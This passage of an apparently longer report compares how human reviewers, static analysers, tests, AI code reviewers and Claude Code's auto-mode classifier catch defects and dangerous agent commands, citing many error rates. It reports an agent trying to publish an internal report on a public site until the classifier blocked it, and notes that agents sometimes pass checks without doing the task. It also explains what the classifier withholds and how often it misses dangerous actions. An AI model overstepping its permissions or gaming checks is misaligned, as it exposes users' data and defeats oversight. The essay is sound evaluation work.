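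The file's position made no difference for one type of defect, but the odds of finding the other type were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) restates the result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected. That understates the difference in odds, which are almost three times as high in the first position, and omits the type of defect that position didn't affect.

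How closely a reviewer reads the refund fix could therefore depend on whether the important file is called "accounts" or "webhooks". Teams can reduce the problem with little effort by having the tool show the riskiest file first or asking reviewers to start in different places.

The size of a change also affects how well people review it. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) describes an experiment in which 50 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones. They did significantly better on the small one. A likely reason is limited working memory, the amount of information that a person can keep in mind while using it. Working memory helps most with defects that a reviewer can see only by putting together separate parts of the code. In the shop's case, one file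 might retry a failed payment while another works correctly only if each payment request arrives once, though each file looks fine alone.

Keeping changes small is therefore good advice, except when splitting a change divides a defect between reviewers. If the retry goes to one reviewer on Monday and the assumption to another on Thursday, neither sees the whole defect. This is a weaker form of Bristowe's objection to splitting up very large changes.

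The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers who take longer find more defects. Basili and Selby found no relation between the time people spent on a program and the number of faults they found. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who took longer were more likely to notice the password in the log, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to notice it. Neither review time nor interruptions were clearly related to whether reviewers noticed the MD5 problem. This fits the reasons reviewers gave, since more reading can reveal a skipped line but can't teach a reviewer that MD5 is broken. However, the reviewers chose their own pace, so more careful people may have both taken longer and found more.

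How reviewers use their time may also matter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and others in which reviewers who spent too little time on a first read of the code took longer to find the defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and found that reviewers who spent longer on the first read found defects faster. A reviewer with eighty changes waiting is likely to shorten that first read.

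### Fatigue and reading speed

None of these experiments measured fatigue. Basili and Selby held each session on a different day because the work was demanding, and the reviewers in both security experiments read a single change, so the miss rates presumably come from people who were fairly fresh. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to give the same person many changes in a row, in random order, and compare the share of planted defects found early and late in the day. Shevchenko's claim about exponential fatigue would need such data to support it.

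Records of real work are a poor substitute for experiments. Agarwal and colleagues point out that studies of public pull requests disagree on whether people check coding agents' work less carefully over time. Even if approvals clearly became faster, the cause could be either fatigue or growing trust in the agent.

Rules of thumb that set a maximum number of lines per hour address a separate problem, since even a rested reviewer can read too fast. A proper test would assign people to different speeds and count what they miss, which none of the experiments above did. They do give a rough idea of how long careful reading takes. The professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged around 230 lines, or roughly 80 lines an hour. Their total time did not differ clearly between reading and testing, and they still missed half of the faults.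 The engineer in Thoughtworks' illustration, who needs 30 minutes to review 500 lines properly, reads about twelve times as fast.

The comparison is a little unfair to modern reviewers because the NASA programs had no comments and the method required readers to reconstruct what every part did. Still, it gives reason to doubt that even a rested engineer would catch most of the defects in a long change with a quick look.

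### Hints, and what they suggest about AI help

An AI reviewer's comments give the human reviewer hints, and two of the experiments tested hints without using AI. One used the seven-item checklist, which Braz and colleagues wrote by hand to imitate what a future tool might generate for each change. A language model could now produce something similar. Every item was relevant, and some pointed towards the two vulnerabilities. Reviewers who used the checklist did not perform statistically significantly better than those who had only been asked to look for security issues.

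The other hint was a warning that the change contained a vulnerability. Braz and colleagues gave it to participants after the first review in the 2021 experiment, without saying what or where the vulnerability was, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed theirs, 20 now found it, including 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. The other 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw, even though they knew there was one in about 140 lines of code. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

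An advisory check that only labels a change as risky would resemble this warning, except that the warning was always right. The result is discouraging for designs that use a risk score to send changes to a human reviewer, because someone who knows that a change is suspect may still not see why. AI reviewers usually name a line and explain the supposed problem, which ought to help more than a general warning, especially when the human reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

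AI comments are also sometimes wrong, and neither experiment included a false or reassuring hint, so the results don't measure automation bias. An experiment on AI help would need code with defects that the AI flags, defects that it misses, and sound passages that it flags by mistake. Only half of the reviewers would see the AI's comments. If the comments help, those reviewers will find more of the flagged defects than the others do. If they rely on the tool, they will find fewer of the defects it missed and reject more of the sound code it flagged.

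The defects that the AI misses are the most important part of such a test. The calculation for a gate placed before a reviewer assumed that the two make independent mistakes. If the reviewer reads the AI's verdict first and checks less carefully when it is clean, the reviewer will miss more of the defects that the AI missed, and the pair could let through more defects than the calculation predicts.

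*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The difference could mean that developers rightly reject poor AI suggestions or that they ignore good ones. Finding out which requires testing with code whose defects are already known.

It is also uncertain how far the older miss rates apply to AI-written code, because people wrote the NASA programs and the changes in both security experiments. If an agent makes fewer textbook mistakes and more that fit no known category, human reviewers will do worse on its code than they did on the SQL injection.

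### Which way the experiments err

Several features of these experiments probably make the measured miss rates too low. Every change in the two security experiments contained a vulnerability, whereas a reviewer at work may approve fifty sound changes in a row and expect the next one to be sound. People tend to overlook what they rarely encounter. The participants also knew that researchers would examine their reviews, and those in the 2022 experiment were asked to take the task as seriously as possible.

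The choice of flaws probably also makes the detection rate higher than it would be in practice. Braz and colleagues picked two common vulnerabilities that a reader could spot from the change alone, and two security engineers confirmed this by finding both before looking at the checklist. Many real defects depend on code that the reviewer never opens.

How participants were selected matters even more for a debate about careless approval. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed were probably more patient than average. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the first review, which they checked by requiring at least one comment. This rule makes sense for studying what attentive people can see. But most changes at Google get no comment beyond the approval, so the rule would exclude some of the reviewers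 whom companies are thinking of replacing.

Other features make the miss rates higher than they would be in practice. The participants had never seen the code before and could not ask its author what it was for. A payment engineer who had worked on the shop's refund system for five years would know that the bank sometimes sends a request twice, and would check that the code handled it. The participants also had little at stake, since their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity and a missed flaw would harm nobody. Each participant worked alone, while some teams have two people read an important change.

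The net effect of these errors depends on the team. The experiments may well underestimate how many defects a reviewer finds when they own the code and have an hour to read a short change. But a 35% miss rate for a textbook flaw is probably the best to expect from someone working through a queue of unfamiliar, agent-written changes.

The two security experiments provide almost no evidence about the false-block rate, because every participant reviewed a defective change and had no sound change to reject by mistake. A gate that misses fewer of the same flaws would still need testing to show that it doesn't block much more good code than a person would.

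## Tests of automated checks against known defects

Researchers can test a gate as they test a reviewer, by running it on code whose defects they already know. They can use hundreds of defects because fatigue doesn't affect a gate, but the source of those defects affects the result. Planted bugs are relatively easy to spot, according to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022), because inserting one usually means changing a single instruction. A tool that does well on planted bugs may do much worse on bugs that programmers introduce by accident. Better tests use real bugs that a project later fixed.

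### Static analysis

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used static analysis tools on 594 past bugs from 15 Java projects. The tools found about 27 of the bugs and missed the other 95.5%.

A tool that warns about many lines will flag some faulty ones for unrelated reasons, so a warning near a bug doesn't prove that the tool found it. Habib and Pradel used software to match warnings to bugs, then checked each candidate match by hand. Researchers have not agreed on a single method for deciding whether a tool found a bug. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* describes a test that applied four methods to the results of five Java tools on 102 real cases of one common bug, in which a program tries to use a missing value.

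The three tools mostly found different bugs, so a team can catch more by running several. But most of the missed bugs probably broke a rule specific to one project, like the shop's rule on refunds, which general tools can't check. The miss rate may also be higher than it would be on new code. If a project's developers already used such tools, they would have fixed the easily detected bugs before anyone could add them to a collection.

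Custom rules could help static analysis tools catch far more defects. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who took problems that human reviewers had raised and rewrote them as rules for a static analysis tool. They concluded that such tools might detect as many as three quarters of all bugs. This estimate of the tools' potential relies on hindsight, since a person had found each problem before anyone wrote the rule. The study does support turning repeated review comments into automated checks, so that reviewers needn't keep making them.

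*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviews 246 security scanners and finds that their checks repeatedly target SQL injection, buffer overflows and a few other well-known flaws. They cover insecure design and weaknesses in logging much less. Human reviewers showed a similar bias towards well-known flaws in experiments by Braz and colleagues, so scanners and reviewers may miss many of the same defects.

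Only 11.8% of the 246 scanners (about 29) are claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability. The others may still find real weaknesses, but a gate that blocks a change over a flaw nobody can exploit will annoy the engineers who have to fix it.

False-block rates for these tools are hard to compare because nearly every scanner's developers test it on their own benchmark, and there is no agreed list of the vulnerabilities in real systems. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, give a rough indication of how much noise the tools produce. They studied 98 abandoned GitHub pull requests that only bots had reviewed, and counted the comments about crashes, vulnerabilities, design problems or similarly important matters. On average, about 28% of the comments from GitHub's own security scanner were about such matters. This figure can't be converted into a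 false-block rate, because the other comments may have been correct but minor, and the sample contains no merged changes for comparison.

### Why passing the tests is weaker than being correct

Tests can miss defects that appear only on inputs they don't cover, but researchers can estimate how many faulty changes were missed by writing more tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that people screened for fairness. AI developers have used it widely to score coding agents. A patch, meaning a proposed edit to the code, counts as a solution if it passes the tests. A later project, SWE-ABS, wrote stricter tests for the same problems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, count 14,446 patches from 39 agents that passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6%.

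The share of passing patches that are wrong differs from the miss rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. Suppose agents submit 100 patches and the tests correctly stop 40. If 11 of the 60 that pass are wrong, then 11 of the 51 wrong patches got through, a miss rate of about 22%. A team that looks only at passing patches can't calculate the miss rate, because it also needs to know how many wrong patches the tests stopped.

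Another way to find what tests miss is to ask the code's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three projects to review patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench problems. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run any tests, but METR told them that the patches had passed.

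METR reports 296 AI patches. The counts by model add up to 265 patches that passed the tests, and the other 31 match the number of failed patches that maintainers reviewed in a side check. Maintainers accepted between about a third and a half of the passing patches, depending on the model.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest score a model could reasonably reach, so if the maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

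The 68% is a rare clue to how often human reviewers stop sound changes. Maintainers requested changes to about 15 of the 47 merged patches, which would be a false-block rate of 32%. That overstates the problem, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, and a request for a small edit is a much less serious setback than a refusal. The projects' standards may also have risen since the patches were merged. But a team would probably switch off a gate that stopped a third of the changes the team had previously accepted.

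The maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. Some patches didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors rather than style. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

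Only the functional errors and the broken code count as defects that the tests missed. Ordinary tests do not check whether the next engineer will be able to follow the code, so a team that replaced its reviewers with tests, however good, would lose the check on quality that led reviewers to refuse some changes.

The agents had one attempt at each problem and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human author would have revised the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, and later models may do better. But a pass would still show only that a change met the check, and agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task.

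### Tests that block sound changes

Tests can also reject valid code. METR's side check included 31 failing patches across 27 problems, and for one problem (3.7%) the tests had rejected a valid patch. That figure is a share of the problems with failing patches, not of valid patches, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. The benchmark's creators had also tried to remove unfair tests, which few companies do systematically.

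Tests can reject correct patches because they are too strict. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI explains that this can happen with tests submitted alongside a change, because their author wrote them to validate that particular change, not every acceptable solution. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the SWE-ABS tests had rejected and decided that eight were sound. In seven of those cases, the test depended on a detail that the problem never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken. They also rechecked 30 patches that had passed every test and found three that were wrong, because each failed on an input that no test used.

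At the online shop, a strict test might cause trouble only months later. If it checks for the exact words "refund refused", it will block a colleague's edit that makes the message more polite, and the colleague will have to change the test. Engineers who often have to change tests to merge harmless edits may stop asking whether a failure is real.

Tests can also be flaky, passing on some runs and failing on others with the same code, for example because they depend on timing or on an outside service. Larger suites are more likely to fail by chance. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, the probability that a sound change passes them all is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, so the suite blocks roughly one sound change in ten.

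When a test fails intermittently, engineers usually rerun it until it passes. This clears most false blocks, but it also lets some real defects through. If a shop's software pays a refund twice only when two requests arrive at the same moment, the test for that defect will fail only occasionally and look just like a flaky test. Rerunning a failed test is therefore a kind of exception to the gate, though few companies would record it as one.

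### Tests that Claude wrote

Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code, so how good the gate is depends partly on the quality of their tests. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, compared tests from Extractor, a tool he built with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to mostly human-written tests from two large projects, the web framework Django and the data analysis library Pandas. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited Extractor's tests, nobody had asked it to.

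In one trial, he undid the program changes that had been introduced with each test and ran the test again. A useful test should then fail. In two other trials, he used mutation testing to count how many small alterations to the code each test detected. AI agents also graded each test's design, and a person verified the flaws they rated as critical.

| | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
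| Tests that failed when the original change was undone | 288 of 298 (96.6%) | 342 of 350 (97.7%) | 334 of 350 (95.4%) |
| Alterations detected in the lines that the change had edited | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Alterations detected in the code that the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 6 of 298 (2.0%) | 5 of 342 (1.5%) | 1 of 344 (0.3%) |

Claude's tests did about as well as the human-written ones. In the first trial, they were at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's, with 95% confidence. Leith also measured tests from commits that credited Claude as a co-author in two other open-source projects, Quay and AWX. Those tests detected 44.8% of the alterations in the code they ran in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, though people may have edited some of them.

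The miss rate for Claude's tests is about 3% in the first trial and about 50% in the two mutation trials. The first trial is easy because undoing a change sometimes removes the whole function that the test calls, and then any test will fail. The mutation trials are harsh because a test may run a lot of code that it was never meant to check. Running a whole suite is fairer, but Extractor's suite and the suite for a similarly sized part of Django still missed about 41% of the alterations. Leith warns that nobody has established what score on such a trial is good enough, so these figures are more useful for comparing tests than for predicting how many real bugs tests will miss.

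Claude wrote a flawed test for a function that looks up an image by its exact path and, if that fails, by part of its name. The test was meant to check that the exact path takes priority, but Claude had set it up with only one image, so both methods gave the same answer. The test still passed after someone disabled the exact lookup. Adding an image with a similar name fixed the test.

None of these trials checks whether a test requires the correct behaviour. For example, one agent took "same refund" to mean the same amount. Its new test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so the first trial would count it as effective, and it might also detect most of the small alterations. But the test would enforce the wrong refund rule and block any engineer who later tried to correct it. Leith's results suggest that Claude is good at writing tests that preserve a program's existing behaviour,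 but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is right.

### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

Shen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer catches defects that the tests miss. They chose 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. After the recheck described above, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before answering.

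The reviewer saw the description of the problem and the code with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands, and write and run its own tests, but it couldn't search the web for the official fix. The instructions told it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so complaints about style didn't count. The study measured both kinds of error:

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
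|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
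| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped, and for Opus nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort. The false-block rates are much lower but are based on only 35 patches, so a measured rate of 6% is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

All the wrong patches had already passed a set of tests, so these miss rates apply to defects that another check had missed. The rates are *c* in the earlier calculation for two checks in a row, which a team needs to know before adding an AI reviewer to its tests. Suppose 1,000 Django patches pass the tests and 167 are wrong, the proportion that the stricter tests found. Opus at medium effort would stop 88 of the wrong patches and miss 79. It would also stop about 48 of the 833 correct patches, roughly one for every two wrong patches it stops. The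 share of correct patches among those merged would rise from 83% to 91%.

Adding a second AI reviewer would help less than one would expect from the reviewers' separate miss rates. Opus at medium effort missed 26 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were unrelated, about 13 wrong patches would have got past both, but 21 did. Requiring both to approve a patch would therefore lower the miss rate only from 47% to 38%. Both models belong to the same family, and a reviewer from another company might have different blind spots.

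At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without producing any reasoning, and six of those approvals were wrong. Across all three models, every review without reasoning ended in approval. These approvals closely resemble those of a tired engineer who hasn't read the change, but they result from a setting that somebody chose to save money.

The reviewer often described the defect and approved the patch anyway. Across the nine settings, it approved wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews it named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it named the defect in part. Haiku at high effort approved 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Anyone who reads only the verdict misses this information. Including rejections, 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches identified the defect, but only 205 rejected the patch for any reason.

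A team could respond by having a person read the comments on approved changes, or by blocking any change about which the reviewer raises a specific concern. The study can't show how many correct changes the second option would block, because nobody counted the concerns the reviewer raised while approving correct changes.

The approvals may also have been reasonable. A model that coded the data classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test for behaviour that the original problem did not require. The reviewer may have detected the behaviour and correctly treated it as not required. Of the other 23 wrong patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 (35%) and Haiku at low effort accepted 17 (74%). These miss rates are lower than those for all 55 patches but still large, and 23 patches are too few to confirm that higher effort helps. The false blocks are equally debatable, since 18 of the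 27 rejections of correct patches identified a real defect that the official fix also had.

Opus seems to have memorized many of the official fixes in training. Given only a description of the problem, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the description didn't contain. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it had memorized fully, and 27% for those whose fix it had memorized only in part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but harder problems could also explain the pattern. The rates could be different for a company's private code, which the model wasn't trained on.

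Two of the three authors, Shen and Zhang, belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a system that puts every change through an AI review gate. This gave them a reason to want good results, but they reported that no setting made a strong gate. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Claude models also decided which reviews had named the right defect, and no person checked those decisions. The authors registered their plan for the Opus part in advance but corrected the labels after seeing the data. Under the original labels, Opus did worse, accepting 55% of wrong patches at medium effort and rejecting 13% of correct ones.

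Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort to see whether verdicts varied between runs, and none changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

Records from open-source projects cover many more AI reviews but can't supply error rates. Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They conclude that AI should not replace human reviewers. But a pull request that no person comments on may be one that nobody wanted, and a low merge rate would be a good sign if the rejected changes were bad. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined over 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools and found that short comments that included a piece of code were more likely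 to lead to a change. This can help designers build tools that engineers will listen to, but engineers may also be persuaded by a comment that is wrong.

### Replaying past incidents

Planted and benchmark bugs may not resemble the ones that cause serious problems at a company. Anthropic instead tested its AI reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them. The company now has the reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge.

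The replay measures what the AI reviewer adds to the existing checks, not its overall catch rate, because those checks had already missed all of these bugs. For example, the existing checks might stop 90 of 100 defective changes, and a replay might show that the reviewer would have caught three of the ten that went on to cause incidents. Its catch rate across all 100 could still be anywhere from 3% to 93%, because nobody has run it on the 90 that were stopped. The replay result is therefore a good reason to use the reviewer alongside the existing checks, but it doesn't support removing them.

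Anthropic doesn't give the false-block rate. Because bugs that cause incidents are rare, even a low rate could block enough sound changes to outweigh the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company merges 10,000 changes in a period and 30 of them later cause incidents. A reviewer that catches ten of the 30 and wrongly stops 5% of the rest would block about 500 sound changes, or 50 for each incident it prevents. At a rate of 0.1%, it would block about ten in total. A company might accept either result if incidents do enough damage, but it can't decide without knowing the rate.

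It also matters whether "caught" means the reviewer would have blocked the change or only mentioned the bug in a comment. The Claude reviews of Django patches show that a model can describe a defect and still approve the change, and an engineer in a hurry might then merge it.

### Written rules that no built-in control matches

A gate can only catch breaches of rules that it can express. Developers who use Claude Code often write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, including security rules such as "never commit secrets". These instructions are text, and how they are followed depends on the model. Claude Code also has built-in controls that work like gates, such as a setting that denies a particular command regardless of what the model does. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how many of the written rules had a matching control.

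The study covered 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model classified 144 of those 870 (16.6%) as rules that a built-in control could apply without extra code.

The model reported too many matches. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages and accepted only 35% of the model's matches. The model had usually identified a command that Claude Code could block but did not account for the condition attached to it. For instance, a developer might write that the agent may publish a package only when making a release. A control can always block the publishing command or always ask for permission, but it can't detect whether a release is under way.

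If 35% of the 144 matches are genuine, that makes 50.4 genuine matches. About 778 of the 870 passages (89.4%) were security rules. The model had found only 67.2% of the security rules among the extracted passages, so the true number was about 778 ÷ 0.672, or 1,157. Dividing 50.4 by 1,157 gives the study's main corrected estimate, 4.4%. A looser standard, which counts a control if it can at least target the right command or file, gives 14.3%.

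The built-in controls therefore cannot fully apply about 95% of these rules. This matters for Bristowe's proposal to turn requirements into policies that a pipeline enforces, which works only if the pipeline can observe what the policy is about. "Do not run this command" is easy to enforce, but "Never log passwords" requires something that can read the logs and recognise a password.

But the gap is partly due to the study not counting controls that require a developer to write code, such as a scanner that looks for passwords before each commit. Many teams have these controls. The study also covered only one product and mostly small, recent projects. More than half of the rules' repositories had no stars on GitHub, so a bank's instruction files might look different. The program that extracted the passages found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, and the rules it missed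 may have matching controls at a different rate.

Yan didn't check whether the developers had switched on the controls that exist. A CLAUDE.md file doesn't show which rules Claude Code will enforce and which depend on the model following them, so a developer can write "never" and wrongly believe that a gate is in place. Some of the remaining rules need a judgement about context, which a team can leave to the agent, to a person who answers permission prompts, or to a separate model such as Claude Code's permission classifier.

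## People and a classifier judging the same dangerous commands

The tests described so far gave people and gates different material, so they can't show whether the two make the same mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment in which both judged the same items, which were commands rather than code changes. Coding agents use commands to install packages, delete things and send data over the network. Claude Code used to ask the user before most of these actions, but in auto mode a second model, called the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

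### How auto mode decides

Suppose the online shop's engineer asks Claude Code to clear out last week's test refunds. The agent searches the code, edits a script and then tries to run a command that deletes records from a database.

Claude Code first applies any permission rules the user has set. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few protected files, so the search and the edit go ahead without reaching the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits are allowed because developers can review them later through version control, which records every change to the code. Everything else, including the delete command, goes to the classifier.

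The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the first stage allows it; otherwise, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A company guarding a payment system might prefer the first stage alone if its engineers would tolerate having roughly one in twelve safe actions blocked.

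Both stages receive the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands and the contents of files, where an attacker could hide instructions, but this can leave out relevant information. In the shop's case, the classifier receives the request and the delete command, but not the earlier output that showed which database the agent had connected to.

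When Anthropic added the agent's text and the results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching dangerous actions. Withholding both of these and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A separate scan checks whatever the agent reads for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The AI reviewers of Django patches failed in a similar way when they described a defect and approved the patch anyway.

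When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. Users can approve a blocked action, but they have to name the specific danger, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

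### A check on actions, not on finished changes

Auto mode does not replace code review. If the agent takes "same refund" to mean the same amount, the mistake is in an ordinary edit inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. The rules do cover a few dangerous code changes, such as disabling a test that guards access control, but the classifier doesn't judge whether the refund logic is right. Reviewers can miss dangerous commands, since a command can wipe a database without leaving any trace in the pull request. By default, the classifier also enforces human review by stopping the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

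Developers don't apply the same care to reviewing code and approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. These habits are self-reported, and respondents probably didn't overstate their carelessness.

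Auto mode may also add to the reviewers' queue. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at companies that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Part of the difference could be because busier engineers are more likely to adopt auto mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

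The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), a miss rate of about 86%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a miss rate of about 11%.

People also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. None of the code review experiments measured fatigue, so this is the closest evidence so far. It isn't a proper test, though, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

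Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since people already missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming files, links 31 of them to prompts that gave the user too little information. A prompt shows a command but not its effect, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

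### What each check adds to the other

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

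The testers alone caught 143 of the dangerous commands, the classifier alone caught 937, and together they caught 943. Adding the testers to the classifier raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. To catch those six extra commands, the testers would still have to answer every other prompt in their sessions.

People were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, about 5%. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models.

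This makes little difference to the total, because people caught so few commands of any kind. The classifier missed 110 of the 910 commands that people approved, so *c* in the earlier calculation for two checks in a row is 12.1%, only slightly above the classifier's overall miss rate of 11.0%. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both checks, compared with the 110 that did.

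A gap between 6 and 16 would be unlikely to arise by chance if each of the 1,053 trials tested a different command, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen, the classifier's 116 misses could come from one or two commands that it nearly always allows. The 89% and the overlap would then depend heavily on which dozen Anthropic picked.

The sum also depends on people behaving the same way with a classifier in place. Users may read a command even less closely if they know a model has already checked it. But a user who gets one prompt a day may read it properly, and the experiment didn't test prompts that infrequent.

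### The earlier error rates

The 17% miss rate comes from a test that Anthropic published in March 2026, using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. A rate of 17% means that the classifier let about nine of them through, and one more miss would have moved the rate by two percentage points. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives:

√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

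A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 7% to 27%. A method better suited to small samples gives 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate in the August experiment falls within both ranges, so the two results don't conflict, but this estimate is too imprecise to confirm the August result.

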